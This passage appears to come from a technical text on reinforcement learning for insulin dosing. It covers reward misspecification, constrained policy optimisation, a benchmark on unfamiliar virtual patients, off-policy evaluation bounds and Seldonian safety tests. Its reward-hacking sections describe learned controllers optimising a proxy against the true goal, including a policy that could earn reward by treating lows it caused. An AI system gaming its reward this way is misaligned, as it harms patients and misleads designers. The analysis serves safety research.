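A reward can also fail because it leaves out something the designer cares about. Researchers call the written reward a proxy and the designer's aim the true reward. Reward hacking occurs when a policy does well on the proxy and badly on the true reward. Two groups have studied it in glucose control. One used health as the proxy and money as the true reward, and the other did the reverse.

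Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) used a simulated environment from Fox, Lee and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020). The earlier paper was an early attempt to dose insulin with deep reinforcement learning, which represents the policy with a neural network. Every five minutes, the controller receives the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and sets the next dose. The proxy reward represented the patient's health with a glycaemic risk measure of the kind described above. The true reward was the patient's expected treatment cost, with an emergency visit for hypoglycaemia priced at $1,350 and insulin at $0.32 a unit.

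Pan and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on the proxy. The larger networks reduced the risk of hypoglycaemia more than the smaller ones, but they gave more insulin, and the treatment cost more overall. One emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin at these prices, so the larger networks must have given more than that many extra units for every visit they prevented.

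By the definition this is reward hacking, although many patients and most physicians would call it better treatment. Pan and colleagues justify their choice by noting that a poorer patient may want the cheapest plan rather than the safest. That is a concern where people ration insulin, but a hospital bill is a poor measure of the harm from severe hypoglycaemia. Their more useful finding for safety is that reward hacking appeared even when the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated, as they were in most of the experiments. Designers therefore cannot rule it out by checking that a reward tracks good outcomes on ordinary data.

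They also proposed detecting bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. They tested three detectors on simulations of traffic and a pandemic, but not on glucose control. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, made patient health the true reward and used a proxy that favoured saving money on insulin. They count a reward as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that a base policy (an existing way of dosing) produces. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves. The table gives their glucose results, where scores closer to zero are better.

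| How they obtained the policy | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Training on the proxy alone | −599.0 |
| Proxy, with a penalty for unusual doses | −74.8 |
| Proxy, with a penalty for unusual combinations of glucose and dose | −47.6 |
| Training on the true reward | −43.4 |

Training on the proxy alone gave a score about eight times worse than the base policy's. The two penalties explain how this happens. In one illustration, a policy gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, so a comparison of individual doses finds little wrong. The shortfall accumulates, however, and glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The more successful penalty compares occupancy, the share of time that each policy spends at each combination of glucose and dose. It uses the chi-squared divergence:

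χ² = sum over all combinations of (new share)² / (base share) − 1

and subtracts a multiple of its square root from the proxy reward. To see the effect, divide the day simply into readings below 54 mg/dL and all others. If the base policy spends 1% of the time below 54 and the new one 4%, the square root of χ² is 0.30. If the base policy spends 10% there and the new one 13%, it is only 0.10. The same increase of three percentage points costs three times as much where the base policy seldom went.

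With this correction, the policy gained about 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought. But Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty size by looking at the true reward, which a designer who needs a proxy usually can't measure. They found that occupancy penalties worked over a fairly wide range of sizes, so the size may not need to be exact. A more basic problem for insulin dosing is that the penalty keeps the new policy's glucose pattern close to the base policy's, so if the base policy causes frequent lows, the new one can too.

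### A separate limit and a changing penalty

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the two quantities apart. Besides a reward R, every step has a cost C, and the designer sets a limit d on the expected total:

maximise J_R = E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ)] while keeping J_C = E[Σ γᵗC(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Here sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the action, and E is the average over many runs. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and a value below 1 makes later steps count for less. If C is 1 for a reading below 70 mg/dL and 0 otherwise, J_C with γ = 1 is the expected number of low readings in an episode. With 288 readings a day, the clinical goal of spending less than 4% of the time below 70 mg/dL becomes a limit of about 12 low readings a day.

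Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only move the difficulty from writing a good reward to writing good constraints. The objection is weaker for insulin dosing than for most problems, because clinicians have already agreed on glucose thresholds and how much time below them is acceptable. The designer still has to write these into the constraint, and may choose something else.

Most methods need a single quantity to maximise. The Lagrangian method combines reward and cost using a penalty weight λ, which can't be negative:

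L = J_R − λ × (J_C − d)

The training procedure changes the policy to raise L and changes λ to lower it. When the policy exceeds its limit, the bracket is positive, so raising λ lowers L and makes each violation more expensive. When the policy is under its limit, the bracket is negative and λ shrinks towards zero, leaving the algorithm free to pursue reward. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d). A downhill step of size α therefore gives the update

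new λ = max(0, old λ + α × (J_C − d))

In this example, the limit is 12 low readings a day, the weight λ starts at 1, and the step size is 0.035, the rate that Kwon and colleagues set for their Lagrangian methods. The policy averages 32 low readings a day in the first batch of simulated days, so λ rises to 1 + 0.035 × (32 − 12) = 1.70. The algorithm retrains the policy with that weight, and the next batch averages 6 low readings a day, so λ falls to 1.70 + 0.035 × (6 − 12) = 1.49.

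A larger lunchtime bolus might gain 1.6 points of reward a day by reducing highs but add one low reading. At λ = 1 its net gain is 0.6. At λ = 1.70 it loses 0.1, and at λ = 1.49 it is slightly worthwhile again. As λ changes, the policy can swing back and forth across its limit, so a developer who stops training at the wrong moment may keep a version that exceeds the limit.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, applies the limit when it chooses each update. It uses linear approximations near the current policy to predict how a small update would change the reward and the number of low readings. It then chooses the update with the largest predicted gain in reward that keeps predicted low readings within the limit and stays inside a trust region, which bounds how far the policy may move at once. Suppose the current policy causes 10 low readings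 a day and the limit is 12. If one update is predicted to add 5 points of reward and 4 low readings, and another 3 points and 1 low reading, CPO chooses the second. A Lagrangian method with λ = 0.5 scores them at 3 and 2.5, chooses the first, and raises λ only after the low readings have occurred. CPO can also exceed the limit, because its predictions use linear approximations and its estimates come from a finite number of simulated days.

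Projection methods update the policy in two steps. Projection-based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO) first improves the reward while ignoring the limit, then moves to the nearest policy that it predicts will meet the limit. In the same example, it would start with the first update, predict 14 low readings, and find the smallest policy change that lowers the prediction to 12. The correction may give up more reward than necessary because it minimises the distance between policies rather than the loss of reward. Constrained Update Projection (CUP) follows a similar pattern.

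### What a limit on the average permits

All these methods limit an expected total, so they can permit a rare but dangerous episode. A policy that keeps glucose above 54 mg/dL for 99 days and below it for all of the hundredth spends 1% of its time below 54. The usual clinical goal is less than 1%, so the policy would meet it on average if that low were slightly shorter. Counting every low reading as 1 also ignores how low glucose fell, as the −1 reward did. The designer can give deeper lows more weight, but then a few deep lows and many shallow ones can add up to the same total.

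Discounting also weakens the limit late in the day. With γ = 0.99, a low reading at the end of a 288-step day counts for about 6% as much as one at the start. If the simulated day begins at midnight, the algorithm can therefore let glucose fall late in the evening with little effect on the discounted total. Limiting the undiscounted total removes this problem.

The limit also applies only to the policy that training is meant to produce, so earlier policies may break it many times. Kwon and colleagues trained each policy for 5 million five-minute steps, equivalent to more than 47 years of treatment. Violations during training are harmless in a simulator but would be unacceptable in a patient. Checking that the final policy meets the limit does not show how many lows occurred during training. Showing that the limit holds with a stated confidence requires a different kind of test, which a later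 section covers.

Some limits can hold on every run. In *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, Mguni, Yang and colleagues give a controller a fixed budget of interventions and remove any action that would exceed what is left. This works because the program can calculate how much of the budget an action will use before choosing it. The program cannot determine in advance whether a dose will cause hypoglycaemia three hours later, so Mguni and colleagues add a short-range forecast that blocks doses.

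In the type 1 diabetes simulator, the controller kept glucose in range 90.9% of the time, 21.5 percentage points more than the best alternative, with no time below range. Every method compared had the same forecast check, so the difference in time in range probably comes from how the controller chooses its interventions. The check may well explain why there were no lows.

### Eight algorithms on unfamiliar patients

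Kwon and colleagues note that Fox and colleagues, like most later researchers, assumed that physiology is the same in training and in use. Kwon's group presented a benchmark without that assumption at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. The benchmark covers type 1 diabetes with a pump and type 2 diabetes with and without one, in children, adolescents and adults.

For each of the nine combinations, the researchers trained a policy on one virtual patient with each of eight algorithms. Three were Lagrangian: PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, which add the penalty weight to two standard learning algorithms, and Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO). The other five were CPO, PCPO, CUP, FOCOPS and CRPO. FOCOPS solves a problem like CPO's with simpler calculations, and CRPO alternates between raising reward and reducing violations of the limit. Training episodes lasted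 one day. The researchers then ran each policy, with no further learning, for seven days on each of the nine other patients in the training patient's group. They repeated the training with three random seeds.

The task was easier than full automation in some ways. The policy recommended boluses and carbohydrate, while the basal rate of any pump stayed fixed. The policy also received the time and size of the next scheduled meal, which a real controller often lacks. The simulation blocked any bolus when the sensor reading was below 70 mg/dL or the last bolus was too recent, so even policies without a shield had some protection. But the researchers also made glucose harder to control by doubling the speed at which type 1 patients absorbed carbohydrate and reducing their sensitivity to insulin.

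The cost function deserves a close look because it determines what the limit restricts. For steady glucose, it starts from these terms:

- below 70 mg/dL, 3 × (70 − G)/20, plus 10 × ((54 − G)/20)² once glucose is below 54
- above 180 mg/dL, (G − 180)/50, plus 4 × ((G − 250)/50)² once glucose is above 250

Other terms penalise high glucose that is still rising and glucose that is falling fast. The program multiplies the result by 0.35. Before scaling, the penalty is 3.4 at 50 mg/dL and 1.4 at 250 mg/dL, so the formula penalises the low clearly more than the high, unlike the risk function r.

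But the formula combines high and low glucose into one total, which was limited to 100 for a one-day episode. A steady 50 mg/dL adds about 1.2 to the total at each step. Taken at face value, the limit would allow about seven hours a day at that level if the rest of the day added nothing. The algorithms were therefore working under a loose limit on overall glucose risk. A policy could satisfy it while missing every clinical goal for hypoglycaemia, so the objection from Laidlaw and colleagues applies in full here.

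The reward also has a weakness, because it is based on two-hour forecasts and rapid-acting insulin lasts longer than that. At each step, a simple model forecasts the next two hours with and without the proposed action, and the main part of the reward is the reduction in predicted risk. This gives the algorithm prompt credit for a good bolus, so it doesn't have to work out hours later which dose helped. But if a bolus causes a low in its third hour, the forecast made at the time of the dose misses it. Once the low is within two hours, both forecasts include the bolus, so its effect largely cancels out. A snack that shortens the low then earns a reward, so a policy could in principle gain reward by treating lows it had caused. The separate cost does register the low when it occurs. Kwon and colleagues also found that policies with higher reward had more time in range, which makes large-scale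 exploitation unlikely, though Pan and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on the correlation alone.

The table shows time in range for the training patients and for the unfamiliar ones, averaged over all diabetes types and ages. The last column gives the rate of events below 70 mg/dL for unfamiliar patients with type 1 diabetes.

| Algorithm | Training patients | Unfamiliar patients | Change (points) | Low events, type 1 |
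|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 | 11.3% |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 | 7.8% |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 | 12.4% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 | 13.3% |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.4 | 13.1% |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 | 11.9% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 | 13.4% |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 | 7.6% |

PCPO never learned to control glucose, so its small gain means little. The other seven algorithms lost 8 to 13 percentage points of time in range on the unfamiliar patients, which for CPO is about two and a half hours a day. Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80% and an average risk r below 5 as examples of what a safe policy should achieve. All seven algorithms met both targets on the training patients, but none met either on the unfamiliar ones. Average risk rose from 4.1 to 5.7 for CPO and from 4.1 to 6.2 for PPO-Lagrangian.

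Time in range alone makes the results for unfamiliar patients look better than they are. Figures around 75% are close to what commercial systems achieve in everyday use, but those systems keep time below range to 1 or 2%. For CPO on type 1 patients, the rate of low events was 12.4% and the rate of high events only 0.3%. These rates are probably not shares of the day, because together with time in range they add up to less than 100%. Even so, most of the policies erred towards too much insulin, which is more dangerous than too little. In type 2 patients without a pump, the rate of low events reached 16.5% for CPO and 20.8% for TRPO-Lagrangian. The benchmark reports these rates only for unfamiliar patients, so we can't tell how many of the lows were already present in training.

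With three seeds per policy, the results are good evidence of a drop but poor evidence for ranking the algorithms. The seven competent algorithms finished within four points of each other on unfamiliar patients, and results for a single algorithm often varied by two to five points between seeds, so this table is not a good reason to choose CUP over CPO. The drop appeared in all seven even though they enforce the limit in different ways, so a cleverer method of enforcement would probably not have prevented it.

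### One training patient or a longer test?

The benchmark seems to change two things at once, the patient and the length of the episode. Longer episodes could plausibly worsen the results, because training only on single days gives a policy little experience of mornings affected by the previous night's insulin and food, and small errors can build up over a week.

Test length is unlikely to explain the gap. According to an appendix to the paper, the researchers also measured performance on the training patients over seven days. If so, both columns of the table come from tests of the same length, and CPO kept its training patients in range for 87.3% of a full week. The longer test may still have worsened results for unfamiliar patients in particular, since a policy that doses for the wrong insulin sensitivity repeats the error every day. Results for each day of the test would show whether this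 happened.

That leaves the change of patient, which can lower the score in two ways. The policy may fit its training patient and misjudge the others, or the others may be harder to control because virtual patient number one in each group might be an easy case. Separating these effects would require training a policy on each of the nine other patients and testing it on the same patient. If those policies averaged 82%, about half of CPO's drop would come from harder patients and about half from poor fit, whereas if they averaged 87%, nearly all of it would come from poor fit. The benchmark does not include this comparison, so the gap is an upper estimate of what a better match between policy and patient could recover.

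Kwon and colleagues also deliberately trained on one patient, to imitate a clinic where data on any individual are scarce. A developer with a simulator could train on hundreds of virtual patients, which would probably narrow the gap, but the benchmark did not test by how much.

Training on more patients would not make the limit protect each of them, because the algorithm would then average hypoglycaemia over patients as well as over days. With ten patients and a limit of 4% of time below 70 mg/dL, a policy could keep nine patients free of hypoglycaemia, leave the tenth hypoglycaemic 40% of the time, and still meet the limit.

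## Estimating how a new dosing policy would perform from past data

Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under one policy, called the behaviour policy, to estimate how another policy would perform. For example, a physician might have months of records showing how often a patient's glucose went low under one dosing policy and be considering a new one. Before the patient takes any dose under the new policy, the physician needs an upper limit on how often glucose would go low.

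Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh set out the standard approach in two 2015 papers. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* shows how to compute a lower limit on a new policy's expected performance that is wrong with probability at most δ, if its assumptions hold. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* uses such limits to decide whether the new policy should replace the old one. Both rely on importance sampling, which reweights the recorded days to represent days under the new policy.

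### Reweighting the recorded days

Suppose the old policy picks each day's lunch bolus at random, giving 6 units with probability 0.8 and 8 units with probability 0.2. The new policy would give 6 units with probability 0.3 and 8 units with probability 0.7. The return is 1 for a day with no reading below 70 mg/dL and 0 otherwise, so the expected return is the probability of a day without hypoglycaemia.

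The new policy gives 6 units 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 times as often as the old one, and 8 units 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 times as often. Importance sampling multiplies each day's return by the ratio for that day's dose, then averages. If the records contain eight days with 6 units, seven of them free of lows, and two days with 8 units, one of them free of lows, the estimate is

(7 × 0.375 + 1 × 3.5) / 10 = 0.61

Under the old policy, two of the ten days had a low. The estimate suggests that the new policy would raise the share of days with a low from 20% to 39%.

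When a day contains several decisions, its weight ρ is the product of their ratios:

ρ = π(a₁|s₁)/β(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/β(a₂|s₂) × …

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy gives dose a in situation s, and β(a|s) is the corresponding probability for the old policy. The estimate is the average of ρG over the recorded days, where G is a day's return.

To see why this estimate is unbiased, let h be one complete day, with every reading, meal and dose. Its probability under either policy is a product of the probability of each dose and the probability of each response by the body. The body's responses to a given dose are the same under both policies, so those terms cancel in the ratio Pr(h|π)/Pr(h|β), which leaves ρ. Summing over all possible days gives

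E_β[ρG] = Σ Pr(h|β) × Pr(h|π)/Pr(h|β) × G(h) = Σ Pr(h|π) × G(h) = E_π[G]

The physician therefore needs only the probabilities with which the old policy chose its doses, not a model of the patient. In the example, suppose that 90% of days with 6 units and 60% of days with 8 units are free of lows in the long run. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.375 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 3.5 × 0.6 = 0.69, which equals the fraction of days that would be free of lows under the new policy.

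An unbiased estimate can still be far off. Each safe day with 8 units adds 0.35 to a ten-day estimate, so one lucky day can change the conclusion. If all ten days had been safe and three had used 8 units, the estimate would have been 1.31, which is impossible for a probability. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of days, and would give 1.0. *Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2017) points out that this version varies less but is biased. With only one recorded day, the weight cancels and the result is an estimate for the old policy. With more days, the estimate shifts towards the new policy's value.

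### From an estimate to a limit

Let X be the weighted return ρG for one day, X̄ its average over n days, and b the largest value X can take (3.5 in the example). Four common methods subtract a margin from X̄ to get a lower bound on the expected return. Subtracting that bound from 1 gives an upper limit on the share of days with a low.

Hoeffding's inequality uses the margin

b × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

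It assumes only that the days are independent and that b is known. The guarantee holds exactly for any number of days, but the margin is wide because the guarantee must cover even the worst distribution within the range.

The empirical Bernstein bound also uses the sample variance V:

√(2V × ln(2/δ) / n) + 7b × ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

This bound makes the same assumptions as Hoeffding's, and its guarantee is also exact. The range appears only in the second term, which shrinks faster than the first, so with enough data this bound is usually tighter.

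Student's t uses the margin t × √(V/n), where t is about 1.66 for 100 days and δ = 0.05. It assumes that X̄ follows a normal distribution, which is nearly true for a large enough sample, so the guarantee is approximate. The table applies these three methods to an average of 0.69 and a variance of 1.10, the long-run values in the example. The estimated share of days with a low is 31%.

| Method | Limit from 100 days | From 1,000 days | From 10,000 days | Guarantee |
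|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 74% | 45% | 35% | Exact |
| Empirical Bernstein | 90% | 43% | 34% | Exact |
| Student's t | 48% | 36% | 33% | Approximate |

With three months of data, neither exact method gives the physician a useful limit, even though this policy chooses between only two doses, once a day. The days also have to be independent, but consecutive days from one person often aren't, because an infection can raise insulin needs for a week.

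The bootstrap estimates the margin by resampling. A program draws n days at random from the n recorded ones, allowing repeats, and recomputes the estimate. It repeats this perhaps 2,000 times, sorts the results, and for δ = 0.05 takes the value 5% of the way up from the lowest. The method needs no formula for the distribution, but it assumes that the recorded days represent it. Hanna and colleagues call such bounds "semi-safe" because that assumption may be false for a finite sample. They also report that, in the second of the 2015 papers, bootstrapping needed about a tenth as much data as exact bounds.

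Bootstrap bounds can fail when the harm is rare. If severe hypoglycaemia happens on one day in 200, there is a 61% chance that 100 days of records contain no cases. Every resample of those records will also contain none, so the bootstrap gives an upper limit of zero. An approximate bound is therefore a reasonable way to screen out bad policies, but weak evidence that a rare event stays below some small rate.

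All four methods also assume that the researcher fixed the new policy before looking at the test data. If a program tests 20 unsafe policies on independent data at δ = 0.05, the chance that at least one passes can reach 64%. Researchers therefore usually choose the policy on one part of the records and test it on another.

### Cutting off the largest weights

Exact bounds get much looser as b grows, and b grows quickly once a day has more than one decision. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (Chandak, Shankar and Thomas, 2021) gives an example with ten decisions, where the old policy may have chosen each action with a probability as low as 0.1. The weight can then approach 10¹⁰, which makes both the Hoeffding and Bernstein margins too wide to be useful.

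The first of the 2015 papers handles this by replacing every weighted return above a threshold c with c itself. Capping returns can only lower the true average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a valid lower bound on the original. If the threshold is the same for every day, the bound is the empirical Bernstein formula with c in place of b. Suppose the largest possible weighted return is a million but most are below 10. With 1,000 days, the second Bernstein term is about 8,600 without capping and 0.09 with c = 10. Because c must not depend on the data used to compute the bound, Thomas and colleagues suggest choosing it from one-twentieth of the records and computing the bound from the rest.

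Cutting off the largest weighted values can only lower an estimate, so it is safe only for a lower bound. If a researcher did this with the harmful days, the result would understate harm. The example avoids this by putting a lower bound on the share of days free of lows and subtracting it from 1. Chandak and colleagues generalise the step to any return with a known maximum. Since the average weight is 1, they can subtract the maximum from every day's return before weighting and add it back afterwards. The shifted returns are all zero or below, so cutting off the most negative weighted values can only raise the estimate, which is safe for an upper bound.

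### Two hundred and eighty-eight decisions

A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If the new policy were 1.1 times as likely as the old one to give each recorded dose, the day's weight would be 1.1²⁸⁸, or about 8 × 10¹¹. If it were 0.9 times as likely, the weight would be about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Most days contain a mixture of high and low ratios, so the extremes exaggerate the problem when the policies are very similar. Suppose the old policy chooses between two pump rates with equal probability and the new one chooses them with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. The ratios are then 1.1 and 0.9. The average squared weight, a rough guide to how many times more data the estimate needs, is 1.01 for one decision and 1.01²⁸⁸, or about 18, for a day of 288 decisions. A thousand recorded days therefore give about as much information as 57 days under the new policy. But if the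 new probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the average squared weight is 1.36 per decision and about 3 × 10³⁸ per day, so no conceivable group of patients could supply enough data.

Per-decision importance sampling helps a little by weighting each glucose reading only by the decisions that came before it, since a dose at noon cannot change a reading at nine that morning. Early readings get moderate weights, but readings near midnight are still weighted by nearly the whole day's product of probability ratios. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation*, conclude that classical importance sampling works only when the sequences of decisions are short and there are many independent sequences from a known behaviour policy.

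### Doses nobody gave and reasons nobody recorded

Importance sampling also requires that the old policy had some chance of giving every dose the new one might give. If a clinic always gave 6 units in a certain situation, its records don't show what 8 units would have done. The PID and MPC controllers in commercial systems compute one dose from their inputs, so their logs usually have no data on what a different dose would have done with the same inputs.

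The calculation still produces an estimate, but it can be misleading. In the two-dose example, suppose the old policy gave 6 units every day and 10% of those days had a low. The new policy would give 6 units with probability 0.3, so every recorded day gets a weight of 0.3. The estimated rate of lows is then 3%, but the true rate under the new policy is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 40% = 31%. The estimate is too low because the data include no days with 8 units, so lows at that dose add nothing to it. A useful check is the average weight, which should be close to 1 but is 0.3 here.

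Unrecorded reasons for a dose cause a different error, called confounding. For example, a person might run on half of all afternoons without logging it. On running days they take 6 units nine times out of ten and 8 units otherwise, and on other days they take 8 units nine times out of ten. After 8 units, they have a low on 70% of running days and 10% of other days. The records show a low on only 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 70% = 16% of days with 8 units, but a policy that always gave 8 units would cause a low on 40% of days. More data makes the error worse in one respect, because the confidence limit tightens around the wrong value.

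The bias disappears if the records include the actual probability of each dose at the time. Running days with 8 units then get a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, other 8-unit days get a weight of 1/0.9 = 1.11, and the estimate returns to 40%. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) proves that known probabilities are enough even when the new policy lacks some of the information the old one used. A program that draws doses at random can log these probabilities, but a person choosing a lunchtime dose cannot. Researchers can estimate them from past behaviour, but if the running is unrecorded, those estimates will produce the same bias.

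### Fewer decisions, learned models and value functions

The simplest remedy for long horizons is to make one decision a day. The diabetes experiments in both papers by Chandak's groups use simglucose. In the variance paper, the policy chooses the bolus calculator's carbohydrate ratio (CR) and correction factor (CF) for the day, and the calculator's formula computes each bolus, so each day needs only one probability ratio. The safety test in the next section uses the same arrangement.

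Evaluating even one decision requires an old policy that varied enough. Suppose the old policy drew the CR from a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and the new policy has the same spread around a different mean. The average squared weight is then e^(d²), where d is the distance between the means. This average is 2.7 for a new mean of 11, 55 for a mean of 12 and about 8,100 for a mean of 13. A clinic can evaluate a small change from its records, but a large one requires far more data or more variation in the settings patients have already used.

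Hanna and colleagues instead fit a model to the records and simulate the new policy in it. They repeat this on resampled data and take a low percentile of the simulated returns as the bound. This method needs no weights, and with a good model its estimates vary much less from sample to sample. But the model must extrapolate to doses that are absent from the records, and if its equations cannot represent the patient, it stays wrong however much data there is. The two models described earlier fit every recorded day but predict 100 and 60 mg/dL for an untried dose, and resampling the same records would not reveal which was right. Hanna and colleagues derive a limit on the model's bias but find it too loose to subtract from the bound in practice.

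Their second method, weighted doubly robust bootstrapping, combines a model with importance sampling. For a single decision and ordinary weights, the underlying idea is

estimate = model's prediction for the new policy + average of ρ × (actual return − model's prediction for the recorded dose)

The weighted correction is small on average if the model is accurate, and it removes any model error as data accumulate. The guarantee is still approximate, and large weights make the estimate unstable. In two test problems, both methods needed far less data than bounds from importance sampling alone.

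Value functions avoid multiplying ratios over a day. The value q(s, a) is the expected return from giving dose a in situation s and following the new policy afterwards. It must satisfy

q(s, a) = E[r + γ × q(s′, a′)]

where r is the immediate reward, s′ the next situation, a′ the dose that the new policy would give there and γ the discount factor. Every five-minute step in the records is evidence about this equation, so a day supplies 288 data points rather than one. Feng and colleagues take all the functions in a chosen class that satisfy the equation closely enough on the data, and use the highest and lowest expected returns among them as limits. They do not need to know the old policy's probabilities.

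The limits are valid only if the true value function belongs to the chosen class. A researcher can reject a class if no function in it fits the data, but a good fit doesn't prove that the class contains the true function, because many functions agree on every recorded step and differ elsewhere. The class still has to be restricted, because otherwise the limits would be infinite for a continuous quantity such as glucose. The method also assumes that the recorded situation includes everything that affects the next reading, which for insulin dosing means at least the insulin still active in the body and the food still in the gut.

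Feng and colleagues tested these limits on simglucose and two standard balancing tasks, using δ = 0.1 and 50 random trials. The limits contained the true expected return in all the comparisons and were much narrower than exact limits from importance sampling. A bootstrap of estimated value functions gave even narrower intervals, but they missed the true value far more often than the permitted 10%, and in one comparison they missed it in every trial. A narrow interval alone is therefore a poor reason to choose a method. The exact method was too cautious in the detailed tests on one balancing task. Its failure rate stayed near zero even when the setting allowed many more failures, so it would probably reject some policies that were safe enough.

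### Six patients in the OhioT1DM data

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Shift-Aware Off-Policy Interval Estimation*, applied a related method to records from six real people with type 1 diabetes, analysing each person separately. The records came from the OhioT1DM dataset, which holds eight weeks of data per patient. They grouped the data by hour, which left about 360 usable transitions per patient, the equivalent of 15 full days. They described the patient's situation by average glucose, average heart rate and carbohydrate intake, and the action was one of five insulin levels.

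The evaluation covered three policies for each patient. Two were learned with reinforcement-learning algorithms, one of them conservative Q-learning, which discourages choices that the data do not support. The third chose doses at random. At δ = 0.05, the intervals for both learned policies lay above the return of the patient's existing treatment, and those for the random policy lay below it. The intervals were narrower than those from an earlier value-function method.

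This result is too weak to confirm that the intervals are valid, although Zhou and colleagues take it that way. Nobody treated these six patients with the new policies, so there is no true value to compare with the intervals. The expected ranking assumes that the learned policies are near-optimal, which is part of what an evaluation should establish. Ranking random dosing below deliberate treatment is also an easy test.

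The choice of variables raises further doubts. The recorded situation omits earlier insulin doses. Rapid-acting insulin works for three to four hours, so the next hour's glucose depends on information the method does not have. The reward penalises low glucose heavily, with −22.5 at 54 mg/dL compared with −5.9 at 250, but it uses the hourly average, so a ten-minute fall to 50 mg/dL incurs no penalty if the hour averages 85. The researchers also leave unrecorded causes of dosing to future work. The method produces fairly narrow intervals from a few hundred hours of data, but a physician could not use them to judge the risk of hypoglycaemia.

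Zhou and colleagues also tested whether lower bounds could rank three policies in two simulated tasks outside medicine. Their cautious version ranked them correctly in 92 and 95 of 100 trials, compared with 37 and 38 for the importance-sampling bound. However, the three policies had almost the same true return, and the researchers defined the correct order by closeness to the behaviour policy. This favours their method, which explicitly penalises distance from the data.

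### Bad days behind a good average

Like the training limits discussed earlier, all these bounds concern an average, which can look good even when some days are disastrous. The return defined earlier is the share of readings in range minus the share below it. One policy might have a return of 0.70 every day, while another has 0.76 on 19 days out of 20 and −0.44 on the twentieth. Both average 0.70, so even a perfect bound on the mean could not distinguish them, although on the twentieth day the second policy leaves the patient hypoglycaemic for longer than in range.

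The variance of the return does distinguish the two policies, since it is zero for the first and 0.068 for the second. But importance sampling corrects only the mean, so a researcher can't use the variance of the weighted returns as the estimate. In the two-dose example that variance is 1.10, while the true variance of a return that is 1 on 69% of days and 0 on the rest is 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.21. Chandak, Shankar and Thomas instead estimate the two terms of E[G²] − (E[G])² separately. For the first term, they weight the squared returns. For the second, they estimate the mean on each half of the data and multiply the results, because squaring a single estimate would also square the weights and introduce a bias.

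The estimator and its limits were tested on simglucose over 100 trials. The new policy was near-optimal, and the behaviour policy's average settings were halfway between those of the new policy and a random one. The exact limits achieved their guaranteed coverage but were wide. Bootstrap limits were tighter, but their error rate sometimes exceeded the permitted 5%. Because the two policies overlapped by design, the test was easier than evaluating a policy that differs sharply from a patient's usual settings.

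Variance has its own blind spot, because it treats unusually good days and unusually bad ones alike. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* estimates the whole distribution of returns instead. For any level v, the estimated share of days with a return of v or less is

(1/n) × the sum of ρ over days with G ≤ v

This works because a share is an average of ones and zeros. The researchers bound the share at several values of v, then use the fact that it can only rise as v rises to bound it at the values in between. The resulting band contains the entire true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ. From it they can bound the median, the variance and the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over a chosen worst fraction of days. For the worst 5% of days, CVaR is 0.70 for the steady policy above and −0.44 for the other.

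In the simglucose experiments, the limits this band gave on the mean were competitive with those from the specialised 2015 method. Across the test problems, its limits on the variance often needed a tenth as much data as the earlier variance method. Limits on CVaR and variance still needed more data than limits on the median, because CVaR and variance depend on rare days. The plots of the full distribution used about 95,000 simulated episodes. If each episode lasted one day, as in the variance experiments, they represent about 260 years of treatment for one person.

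The band can also allow for a difference between the people who supplied the data and those who will use the policy. If the share of days at or below any return differs by at most five percentage points between the two groups, widening the band by five points keeps the guarantee. A 2% upper limit on very bad days would then become 7%. The five-point figure needs support from other evidence, because the old patients' records can't show whether it is large enough.

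## Changing a bolus calculator only after a statistical safety test

A physician can use a bound computed from old records to decide whether to change a patient's bolus settings, adopting new ones only if the bound shows that low glucose will not become more common. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) built a general framework around such rules, with insulin dosing as one of its examples. It named algorithms of this kind Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

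### What the algorithm has to guarantee

A Seldonian algorithm must satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the data, such as six months of one patient's daily records. The whole learning algorithm, a, takes in data and returns a policy, so a(D) is the policy it returns for those records. The function g measures a policy's harm, and a value of zero or less is acceptable. Pr means probability, and δ is the largest acceptable chance of returning a harmful policy. With δ = 0.05, the algorithm may return a harmful policy for at most 5% of the data sets it might have received.

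For a change of treatment, Thomas and colleagues define harm by comparison with the starting policy:

g(θ) = E[r′(H) | θ₀] − E[r′(H) | θ]

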